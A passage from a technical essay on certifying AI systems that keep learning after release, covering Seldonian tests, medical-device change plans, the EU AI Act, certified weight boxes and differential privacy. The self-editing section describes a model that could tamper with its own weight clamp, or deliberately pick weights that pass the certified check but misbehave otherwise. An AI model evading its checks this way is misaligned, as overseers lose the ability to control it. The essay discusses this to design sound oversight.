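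A change in the population also means that "No Solution Found" is not always an acceptable result. In the children's clinic example, the version already in use fails 6 per cent of the time, and it stays in use if the test rejects every update. The developer needs another fallback, such as sending children's scans to a radiologist.

Someone may also have tampered with the data. In 2020, Ozisik and Thomas showed that some Seldonian reinforcement learning methods are very sensitive to even a few corrupted records, and they proposed a more robust one. A simple count of failures is less sensitive. If an update truly fails in 120 of 2,000 cases, an attacker would have to relabel 75 failures as successes for the update to pass with Hoeffding's bound. An auditor who is confident that at most 10 records are corrupt can add 10/2,000, or half a percentage point, to the upper bound and keep the guarantee.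 But when the algorithm weights its cases, one false record can count as much as dozens of ordinary ones.

### Change plans for medical devices

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers several legal responses to models that change after their audit. One is to regulate how developers allow the models to change. American medical device law already does something similar, while aviation regulators still focus on systems that stop learning before approval.

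A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can get future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes that the plan covers without a new marketing application for each, though other modifications may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA published a draft of its guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, followed by the August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The recommendations in the guidance are not binding.

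Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts that a plan should have: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan resembles a Seldonian algorithm because the description limits the candidates and the methods include the test that each candidate has to pass. For the diagnostic software, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the failure rate on 2,000 new cases is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The impact assessment would be a natural place to calculate the combined risk of all the updates.

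The guidance does not exclude devices that learn continuously. A plan can include changes that software installs automatically, and changes that adapt a device to one hospital or one patient. But the manufacturer has to specify in advance these changes and how to validate them, so a plan that set no limits on what a device could learn from its data would not be enough. The approach is easiest to apply when the manufacturer trains a new version offline, tests it and releases it frozen. In 2019 the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically used algorithms locked before marketing. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, an early device with a change plan, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

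The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. These systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a "substantial modification" normally requires a new one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

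It is unclear what counts as pre-determining the result of learning. Since the article mentions performance as well as the system itself, a sensible reading is that the provider sets limits on how performance may change and shows that the system will stay within them. A stricter reading would make the exception cover almost nothing, because nobody knows in advance what a system will learn from future patients, while a looser one would cover anything the approved learning rule might do. A Seldonian test could support the claim that a system will stay within the limits, if the authorities accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. The treatment of evolving systems was still under discussion in June 2026, when the think tank CERRE published Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

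The Act's high-risk obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows the proposed changes in the text of the Act.

Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the inputs it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Such loops can also make a statistical test misleading. Suppose software decides which patients get a biopsy, and the hospital learns the true diagnosis only for those patients. A tumour the software misses never enters the held-out data as a failure. An update could miss more and more tumours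 while its observed failure rate stayed at 2 per cent, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make the bound look more precise. The hospital could correct this by following up a random sample of patients the software did not select, but it would have to pay for those examinations and justify them to patients who probably don't need them.

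## Confining updates to a region of parameters proved safe

A Seldonian algorithm needs new test cases for every update. A developer could avoid this by proving once, before release, that every set of weights in some region is acceptable, and then keeping the weights inside that region during later updates. Engineers do the same when they clamp a flight controller's gain between fixed limits, but for a neural network a computer has to find the region.

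### Two models with the same outputs

The proof has to start from the system's actual weights, because the same learning rule can affect two identically behaving models very differently. For example, a model that computes w₁ × w₂ × x behaves the same with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), since both products are 1.

Suppose that for x = 1 the correct output is 2, and that the error is half the squared difference from 2. The model learns by gradient descent, the standard rule, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.001, the weights (1, 1) become (1.001, 1.001), and the output rises from 1 to 1.002. The weights (10, 0.1) become (10.0001, 0.11), and the output rises from 1 to 1.1, a change about 50 times as large. With a step size of 0.03, the first model's output gradually approaches 2, while the second model's output jumps to 4, then to −2,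 then to about 10. An auditor who had read the learning rule and tested both models on every possible input before training would have found no difference between them.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rescaling to prove that no amount of testing a model's inputs and outputs can certify how it will behave after even one update. An auditor therefore needs the model's starting weights as well as the learning rule's code.

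### From one set of weights to a box

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what such an audit should establish. Let w be the weights at the time of the audit, which here are the learned state. Let D′ be whatever data arrive later, and M(w, D′) the change that the learning procedure makes in response. A function φ scores how badly a model does on a case with input x and correct answer y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The procedure M is a *δ-safe update mechanism* if

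for every dataset D′, the average of φ(w + M(w, D′), x, y) is at most δ.

The average covers cases from a known task, usually the one the model learned before release. With δ = 0.1, accuracy on that task cannot fall below 90 per cent, whatever D′ contains.

Since D′ could come from an attacker or contain nothing, the definition can't require the model to learn anything from it. A procedure that never updates the model is δ-safe as long as the initial model was acceptable. The difficulty is allowing some learning while remaining δ-safe.

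Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region of possible weights that includes the starting weights and in which every point meets the limit. Any learning procedure becomes δ-safe if a final projection step moves each proposed set of weights to the nearest point in the region. A region containing only the starting weights qualifies but allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large one. Searching among regions of every shape is intractable, so the experiments use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper bound. Projection then means clamping each weight separately. If the model has to preserve several earlier tasks, its weights must stay within the overlap of those tasks' boxes.

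Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂ and must stay positive. The auditor certifies the box in which w₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and w₂ between −1 and 2. The lowest output in the box is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so every point in it meets the requirement. An update on new data would then move the weights to (2, −3), where the output is −1. Clamping each weight to its certified range leaves w₁ at 2 and raises w₂ to −1, giving an output of 1.

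The auditor needed no information about the data or the algorithm that produced the change. But the box also blocks harmless updates. Weights of (5, −3) would give an acceptable output of 2, but the clamp would still move them to (2.5, −1).

### Calculating a floor for the whole box

In a larger network, the worst point of a box is not obvious. *Interval bound propagation* finds a safe estimate of the worst output by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Suppose each weight in the earlier model, w₁ × w₂ × x, can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and x = 1. From (1, 1), the first layer's output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The second weight lies in the same range, so the final output lies between 0.81 and 1.21. From (10, 0.1), the first layer's output lies between 9.9 and 10.1 and the second weight between 0 and 0.2, so the final output lies between 0 and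 2.02. No test of outputs could find this difference, because the model gives the same output at both starting points for every x.

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. For each test image, the auditor compares the correct label's lowest possible score with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label's score is still higher, every network in the box classifies that image correctly. The share of images that pass is a certified minimum accuracy for every network in the box, and calculating it takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

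The search for a large box alternates between widening the box and, while the floor is too low, raising a penalty that pushes the limits back in. Accuracy is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which changes smoothly. A final calculation checks the box against real accuracy.

The largest box does not always leave the most room for learning the next task. In one run, the search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that left the most room had come early. Later rounds seemed mainly to widen the limits of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that affect it most stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them when new data arrive.

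These results come from a sample of cases, so a guarantee for the whole task needs a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 held-out cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, or 3.6 if the developer may choose among ten saved boxes. One margin covers all the infinitely many points in a box because the calculation already uses the worst case in the box for each image.

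### Certified and measured accuracy

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes InterContiNet, an earlier system of this type. It trains a network on one task, shrinks a box around the weights until the guaranteed minimum accuracy within the box reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy, and then learns the next task inside that box. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set at 95 per cent, the guaranteed minimum on that task was about 90.5 per cent for all later training.

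When the researchers lowered the fraction to 5 per cent, the accuracy they could guarantee was below 5 per cent, yet the measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The floor can therefore be a very poor predictor of actual accuracy. InterContiNet's floors also apply only to the training pictures, because Wołczyk and colleagues calculated them on those pictures and added no margin for new ones.

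A standard benchmark, Split-MNIST, shows what such restrictions can cost. It divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one pair after another. Researchers then test it on all the pairs in one of three ways:

| What the network has to decide | InterContiNet | Best of the other methods | Network trained on all digits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit it is, given the pair | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
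| Which of two groups it belongs to, where each group has one digit from every pair | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Which of the ten digits it is | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

The other methods in this comparison neither store old examples nor offer a guarantee, and they also forget a great deal in the two harder versions.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the same benchmark 100 times with a small network. Every continual learning method did well when given the pair. In the harder versions, accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. Their own method was competitive with the alternatives at naming the digit, and in the version with two groups it stayed more accurate than they did on the first pair. It also certified a minimum level of performance under any future training. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving little room for learning. Their method took 13 seconds on average to find a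 box, compared with 52 for InterContiNet.

Even so, the boxes could be very restrictive. In the ten-digit version, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair of digits. Fixing the weights that mattered most for the first pair and searching for a box among the rest raised this to at most 39 per cent. When the researchers used a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, though it varied widely between runs. How much the system can learn under the guarantee may therefore depend heavily on a forecast of future experience, even though the guarantee itself never does.

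Storing old examples also helps, because the program can then calculate a new box around the current weights whenever it runs out of room. With 15,000 stored examples, it was better at naming the digit than A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old data. But each recalculation draws only 200 examples per task, and Hoeffding's margin for a sample of that size is almost 9 percentage points.

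The other experiments used larger networks and updated only a small part of them. For Split-CIFAR, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers trained a whole 18-layer network on the first task and then updated only its last layer. The method again gave certified floors, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that it matched or exceeded methods without guarantees across the benchmarks overall.

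For hate speech, they used commercial and open language models to turn each comment into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer to classify these lists. They certified a box for this layer on a collection of comments called Jigsaw, then updated the layer on five other collections. Its accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than that of an uncertified method and sometimes as good or better. The certified floor on Jigsaw accuracy was lower than the measured accuracy, but still substantial in many cases. The researchers also trained a classifier of positive, neutral and negative reviews on English and updated it on other languages, with similar results. It kept its measured performance on English, and the certified floors were again lower but informative. With several of the language models, it did about as well on the new languages as the uncertified method.

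These results are useful for content moderation, where a developer might well want to retrain a small classifier every week. They don't show that anyone can certify updates to a language model, because the language models themselves were not updated.

### Forbidden moves

For an agent that acts step by step, accuracy on a sample of cases is often the wrong specification. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certified boxes for agents that must never make certain moves. In one of their environments, Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal on a small grid without falling into holes. The developer lists every square from which some move could end in a hole, and the specification requires the agent's preferred move on each one to be safe. Because the list is complete, this guarantee needs no margin for sampling error.

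The search again needs a smooth substitute. The obvious choice is the total probability of the safe moves, but this can rise even as the agent comes to prefer an unsafe move. Suppose an agent has two safe moves, with probabilities of 45 and 15 per cent, and one unsafe move, with a probability of 40 per cent, so it prefers a safe move. If the probabilities change to 38, 23 and 39 per cent, the total for the safe moves rises from 60 to 61 per cent, but the agent now prefers the unsafe one. Anisimov and colleagues therefore require the total to exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the number of safe moves. Here that is two thirds, so at least one safe move must have a probability above one third, while the unsafe move must have less than one third. The preferred move is therefore safe.

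Ten agents learned to cross one lake and then trained on a second lake with holes in different places. The table shows how they did afterwards, averaged over the ten:

| Training on the second lake | Dangerous squares of the first lake with a safe preferred move | Crossings of the first lake without a fall | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
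| Clamped to the certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clamping did not reduce the agents' performance on the second lake, except for a modest drop on the largest grid, which was eight squares by eight. The certificate covers only the holes in the first lake, so it would have held even if the agents had fallen into every hole in the second. It also does not guarantee that the agents still reach the goal on the first lake, and after the update one of the ten no longer did.

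The method requires a finite list of situations, a label for every dangerous move and an agent that always takes its preferred action. A later paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, adds tests on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

### What the certificate leaves out

A box certified for one property on one task provides no guarantee about anything else. The hate-speech classifier keeps a minimum accuracy on comments like those in Jigsaw, but its behaviour on other comments can change in any way the box permits. Even on the certified task, an updated classifier could meet a floor of 90 per cent while misclassifying every comment in one dialect, as long as those comments make up no more than a tenth of the total. A developer who thinks of this in advance can certify a separate floor for each dialect, but the box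 will then be smaller.

The box also has to contain everything that changes. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer. In some systems it uses running averages of the data seen so far, which are part of the learned state even though they aren't weights. Wołczyk and colleagues excluded such networks because they could not foresee how the averages would change. A language model that stores notes about its users would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

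Depth is the main technical obstacle. Interval bound propagation treats each value in a layer as if it could vary independently of the others, which is often false. Suppose a first-layer value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units in the next layer copy it, and the output is the difference between the two copies. The true output is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, and changes to the early layers pass through all the later ones. In a deep network, the search can therefore leave the early layers almost fixed and allow substantial changes only in the last few. But for a single final layer, the calculated worst case for each example is exact, which helps to explain why the language experiments produced informative floors. The certificate also has to hold for many weights that no data would produce. Methods that calculate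 the states reachable from altered data try to avoid covering these unnecessary cases.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a less demanding way to confine a whole language model. A filter removes the parts of each update that would affect the model's responses to a sample of harmful prompts. If all those prompts produced the values (1, 0) at some layer, training could freely change the weights that multiply the second value without changing the model's answers to the sample. A new harmful prompt that produced (1, 1) might get a different answer, and the method gives no guarantee for it. In practice, the filter also allows changes that have a very small effect on the responses to the sample.

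This approach depends on the sample representing harmful requests in general, and there is evidence that it does not. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compared four methods for locating the parameters responsible for a model's safe behaviour. The regions they identified varied with the dataset, and the overlap between regions did not stabilise as the researchers added datasets.

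Drift bounds, which limit how far the weights may move, need no such sample, but they are hard to translate into limits on behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) bounds the change in a model's rate of unsafe answers. The bound includes a constant for how sharply that rate can vary with the weights, which the researchers did not estimate. They describe the bound as a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate. If the starting model was unsafe, the same bound limits how much it can improve.

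### Models that edit their own weights

Where a certified box exists, its guarantee holds no matter who or what proposes the updates. This could become important because some models can now propose their own. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model wrote code to change its weights, without gradients or any other training algorithm, and could test each change on practice problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. When a model updates itself this way, part of the learning rule is the model's own reasoning, which an auditor can't read in advance like ordinary code.

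Fan and colleagues' software refused certain edits, such as changes to the output layer, but did not confine edits to a certified region. In the sessions that produced the best results, it also tested each finished edit on reserved problems, but let the model decide whether to submit it. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits in five of eight such sessions. In an earlier set-up without the reserved problems, a 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) replaces the model's decision with a fixed hidden test and keeps only the edits that pass. The improved model then writes the next edit. Using the same hidden problems to judge many successive edits can gradually make the results misleading, as with any reused test data.

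A certified box would have ensured that the 9-billion-parameter model's weights still met the floor after its edit, however poor the model's reasoning. But nobody has published a useful box for all the weights of a model this size, and present methods are unlikely to produce one because their bounds are so loose. A developer could more realistically certify a small layer and let the model edit only that layer.

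The model must also be unable to alter the clamp. If code the model writes could change the stored limits or skip the projection, the proof would remain correct but would no longer apply to the system. An auditor can check this by examining a small amount of ordinary software, as with the list of functions an agent may call. An editor that reasons about its goals poses a further risk. Ordinary training adjusts the weights within the box to improve performance on new data, whereas a model with a harmful aim could deliberately search the box for weights that meet the certified property but misbehave in some other way. The certificate would hold in both cases, so the choice of property matters more when the editor is capable.

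When a customer downloads a model and trains it privately, the developer can't apply the clamp. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a system that certifies after training that a modified model differs from a trusted original only in permitted ways, such as by a limited amount or in a limited number of weights. This would reveal a customer who had gone further than agreed. The developer would still have to prove that every permitted change is safe.

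## Limiting the influence of each experience: private training and reachable sets

A learning rule can limit how much any one piece of experience affects the weights, whereas a certified box limits where the weights can go. Computer scientists developed this approach to protect privacy. If a hospital publishes a model trained on its patients' records, nobody should be able to tell from the model whether a particular person's record was included. *Differential privacy* makes this requirement exact, and it is a property of the learning rule that holds for every dataset.

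### The definition

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Let M be a learning procedure that uses random numbers, so the same data can lead to different learned states. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of learned states,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means each record has less influence. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, and the guarantee is called pure when δ = 0. Under pure privacy with ε = 1, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7.

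Suppose an assistant counts how many of its 1,000 users prefer short answers, and stores the count plus random noise. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e for each unit of distance from its centre. If one user's preference changes, the true count moves by 1, so the density at any stored value changes by a factor of at most e. The assistant still learns roughly how many users prefer short answers, because the stored number is within 5 of the true count more than 99 per cent of the time.

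Because the definition covers every pair of datasets, an auditor can prove before release that a learning rule satisfies it, without predicting what the system will experience. The proof does not depend on the starting weights either, as *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) notes for the standard method of private training. The guarantee also applies to everything the system later computes from its learned state, including its answers.

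The protection weakens quickly for groups of records. Changing ten records is the same as changing one record ten times, so the limit becomes e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the system would have a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring some harmful habit without an attacker's records. One malicious record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten coordinated records can raise it to at most 2.2 per cent. With fourteen, the upper limit on the probability passes 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer restricts how likely the habit can become, although a real attack might achieve much less.

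The one-in-a-million figure was an assumption. Differential privacy can't establish it, because the definition compares two possible histories without showing that either leads to acceptable behaviour. Barez's imaginary CodeBot became more compliant because many legitimate users objected to its refusals. It could learn the same thing under private training, which is meant to pick up patterns that many people share.

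### Private gradient descent

The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary gradient descent:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each, which is the change in the weights that the example calls for.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C = 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.5 alone.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the weights.
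4. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, keeps track of the total ε and δ over all steps.

Without clipping, a single extreme example could have a gradient large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise. Under pure differential privacy, the total ε is at most the sum of the values for each step, so ten steps at ε = 0.1 give at most 1. More refined accounting methods give smaller bounds for the same training run.

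A system that learns indefinitely can keep its guarantee for each record if it discards each record after one update. But a user who writes every day keeps supplying new records. With ε = 1 per message, fourteen messages from the same person can have as much influence as the fourteen malicious records above. A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one user as a single record, which normally requires more noise or a limit on how much each user contributes.

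### A private language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can therefore change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny δ.

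Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the clipping length, which would protect a sequence poorly if an observer knew which batch it was in. Much of the protection came from choosing the batches at random from 13 trillion tokens of training data, which gave a sequence roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch.

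*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), says that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. To test for memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

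Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test with 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. One of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string too random to guess. Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages were in Google's training data.

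Their result is compatible with the guarantee, because Google counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. Google's sampling alone could include a document up to seven times, and seven copies raise the limit from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. An auditor who reads "ε ≤ 2" therefore needs to know what counts as one record.

The protection also appears to reduce factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent and the non-private Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text the two models wrote on scientific topics and found average scores of 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 for Gemma. The models follow different training recipes, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Still, one would expect a method that suppresses information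 found in only a few sequences to reduce factual knowledge.

### Auditing the proof and auditing the code

These guarantees apply only if the program does what the proof describes. An auditor can test this with an attack. The auditor trains many models on D and many on D′, which contains one extra record, and guesses from each finished model whether its training data included that record. If the program is correct, the rate of correct "yes" guesses can be at most about e^ε times the rate of false ones.

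Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a published training method that claimed ε = 0.21, which allows a ratio of about 1.23. The extra record was a mislabelled picture of a handwritten digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The attack flagged 4,922 of 100,000 models trained with the record as having been trained with it, and 174 of 100,000 trained without it. The ratio is about 28, and after allowing for chance, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

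The program's error was to divide by the batch size, 4,096, twice. It divided each example's gradient before clipping it, as part of taking an average, and divided again when calculating the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The program did not match the mathematics, so an auditor who checked only the mathematics could have missed the error. In Rohrs's counterexample, by contrast, the proofs relied on false assumptions about the plant.

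Similar mistakes are common. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested deliberately faulty programs with a stated ε of 1.27. One program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, and the audit showed that its ε was above 35, which is practically no protection.

A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) applied three auditing methods to a correct program with a true ε of 8 and obtained lower limits on ε of 3.3, 4.7 and 6.7. If the program's ε had been falsely stated as 7, none of the three methods would have detected the error.

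Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, instead examine the program's internal steps. Their tool runs the program on D and records what each noise-adding function returns. It then runs the program on D′, making those functions return the recorded values. Any other difference between the two runs means that private data have leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on them. The tool also checks whether one record changes the input to a noise function by more than the programmer declared. For instance, if a program doubles a count before adding noise, one person can change the result by 2, and noise designed for a change of 1 is too weak.

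Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, and stopped at the first error in each implementation. Their method still depends on trying suitable pairs of datasets. Some specialised programming languages can prove that the code itself is private, but developers rarely use them because they would have to rewrite existing systems.

### Calculating what altered data could do

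Differential privacy uses noise to hide the effect of a changed record. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds that effect. The method starts from a known dataset and a limit on how many examples could differ. At each training step, it computes an interval for each parameter that contains all the values those changes could produce. Together, the intervals enclose the reachable set. The calculation assumes that the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the step size are fixed.

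If the altered examples can be anything, the program also has to clip the gradients, here by limiting each number in them. With one parameter, 100 gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, and a step size of 0.1, replacing one example can change its gradient by at most 2. Five replacements can change the sum of the gradients by at most 10, their average by at most 0.1, and the parameter by at most 0.01.

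Using the actual gradients usually gives a tighter bound. Suppose they add up to 20, with the five smallest adding up to −3 and the five largest to 4. The sum is highest if the five smallest become 1, which gives 20 + 3 + 5 = 28, and lowest if the five largest become −1, which gives 20 − 4 − 5 = 11. A parameter that starts at 1 would normally move to 0.98, and with any five examples altered, it ends between 0.972 and 0.989.

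In the next step, the 95 unaltered examples also add to the uncertainty, because their gradients depend on a parameter now known only to within an interval. The interval therefore widens faster than a fixed 0.01 per step.

Some of this widening is real, but much of it comes from the method of calculation. Interval arithmetic treats the two m's in the running average's formula, m + 0.1(x − m), as if they could differ, so it combines the highest value of the first with the lowest value of the second. The calculated range therefore grows by a tenth at each step, although the true range shrinks by a tenth. After 44 steps the calculated range is 66 times as wide as at the start.

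The same thing happens if five of 100 examples can change at every step. If the gradient of each unaltered example is m − x and clipping does not affect it, the calculated interval extends about 0.54 to either side after 20 steps, although no permitted change could move m by more than about 0.09.

Having many parameters introduces further error because the method picks the worst five examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker would have to alter the same five for all of them. More exact calculations are slow. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have the wrong label, the interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. An exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

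### Certified results

Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small networks trained on large batches with few passes through the data. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts household electricity use, they could bound the average error even if all 10,000 records in a batch changed slightly.

In another experiment, they adapted a small image network to a new kind of abnormality in retinal scans, training only its final dense layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this training. They also certified limits on the error of a larger network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car, but again trained only its last few layers.

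On handwritten digits, an older method gave stronger guarantees against wrong labels than Abstract Gradient Training did, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. The older method trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data, so each wrong label affects only one model, and then combines their predictions by vote.

Reachable sets can also reduce the noise that differential privacy requires when a system keeps its weights secret and releases only its predictions. The usual method adds enough noise to cover the largest change that one record could cause in any prediction. If a certificate shows that a prediction would stay the same after 15 records were replaced, much less noise is enough. In three tests, Sosnin and colleagues kept nearly full accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed.

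### From altered data to new cases

If replacing any one training example would barely change a model's errors, the model can't depend much on accidents of its dataset, so it should do about as well on new cases as on its training data. Researchers have used this idea, called algorithmic stability, for decades, but their proofs usually need assumptions that neural networks don't meet. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses Abstract Gradient Training to calculate the stability instead.

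The difficulty is that the calculation concerns one observed dataset, while a generalisation bound averages over all the datasets that might have been drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also calculate the stability of datasets that differ from the observed one in k of its n examples. Let G_k be the most that one further replacement could change the loss for any such dataset, and let B be the largest value of G_k e^(−βk) over all k. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

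expected gap ≤ B × exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8)

Here δ is the chance that the observed dataset was misleading, and β sets how quickly a dataset's importance falls with its distance from the observed one. If β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. With this β and 500 examples, a dataset that differs in 22 of them counts for a little over a third as much as the observed one, and one that differs in 100 counts for about one per cent as much.

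Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the bound on small classifiers with 16 units in each hidden layer, trained mostly on 500 examples. Some classified the outputs of frozen language models, for example to detect hate speech. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with valid proofs, and calculating them took a few seconds. They became looser with more layers and longer training, as expected from the widening intervals. Like Xu and Raginsky's information-theoretic bound, the bounds limit an average over possible datasets and assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A separate bound for the specific model a developer has trained is considerably looser.

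### When all the data are new

Before release, an auditor has none of the data that a system will learn from. Differential privacy still applies because its guarantee holds for any dataset. Each future user's record will have little influence, even if the population changes completely. But if all n records may differ from anything the auditor has seen, the limit on their combined influence is e^(nε), which is too loose to rule anything out, so the auditor can't conclude anything about what the system will learn from its users as a whole.

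Abstract Gradient Training normally needs a dataset, so it is more useful after release. A hospital could collect a month of cases, calculate the reachable set for up to five false records, and install the update only if every state in that set meets the specification. This would protect against tampering and occasional errors, as long as no more than five records are false.

The calculation can also allow every example to change, in which case it needs no data. With gradients clipped to between −1 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, no parameter can move by more than 0.1 per step. After 100 steps, each parameter is within 10 of its starting value, whatever the users did. If the auditor has certified a box that extends 0.5 to either side of each parameter's starting value, the parameters are guaranteed to stay inside it for the first five steps.

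A developer could make the bound last indefinitely by shrinking the steps. If the first step size is 0.05 and each later step is 10% smaller than the one before, the total movement can never exceed 0.5. But the steps soon become so small that the system almost stops learning. Clamping the weights to the box instead lets the system keep taking full-sized steps inside it.

Clamping also works with private training. The limits of the box are fixed before any data arrive, so applying them after each noisy update doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. An auditor could then prove that, even on wholly new data, the weights will always meet the certified property and no single record will have much influence on which of the permitted weights the system reaches.

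## Testing sampled futures: language agents that learn on the job

A clamp needs a region of states proved safe, and nobody knows how to calculate one for all the text that a language agent might take in. Developers can still run the agent through simulated futures before release and measure how it behaves. The results depend heavily on which futures they include, as recent experiments on cheating show.

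### How one accepted cheat changes a team

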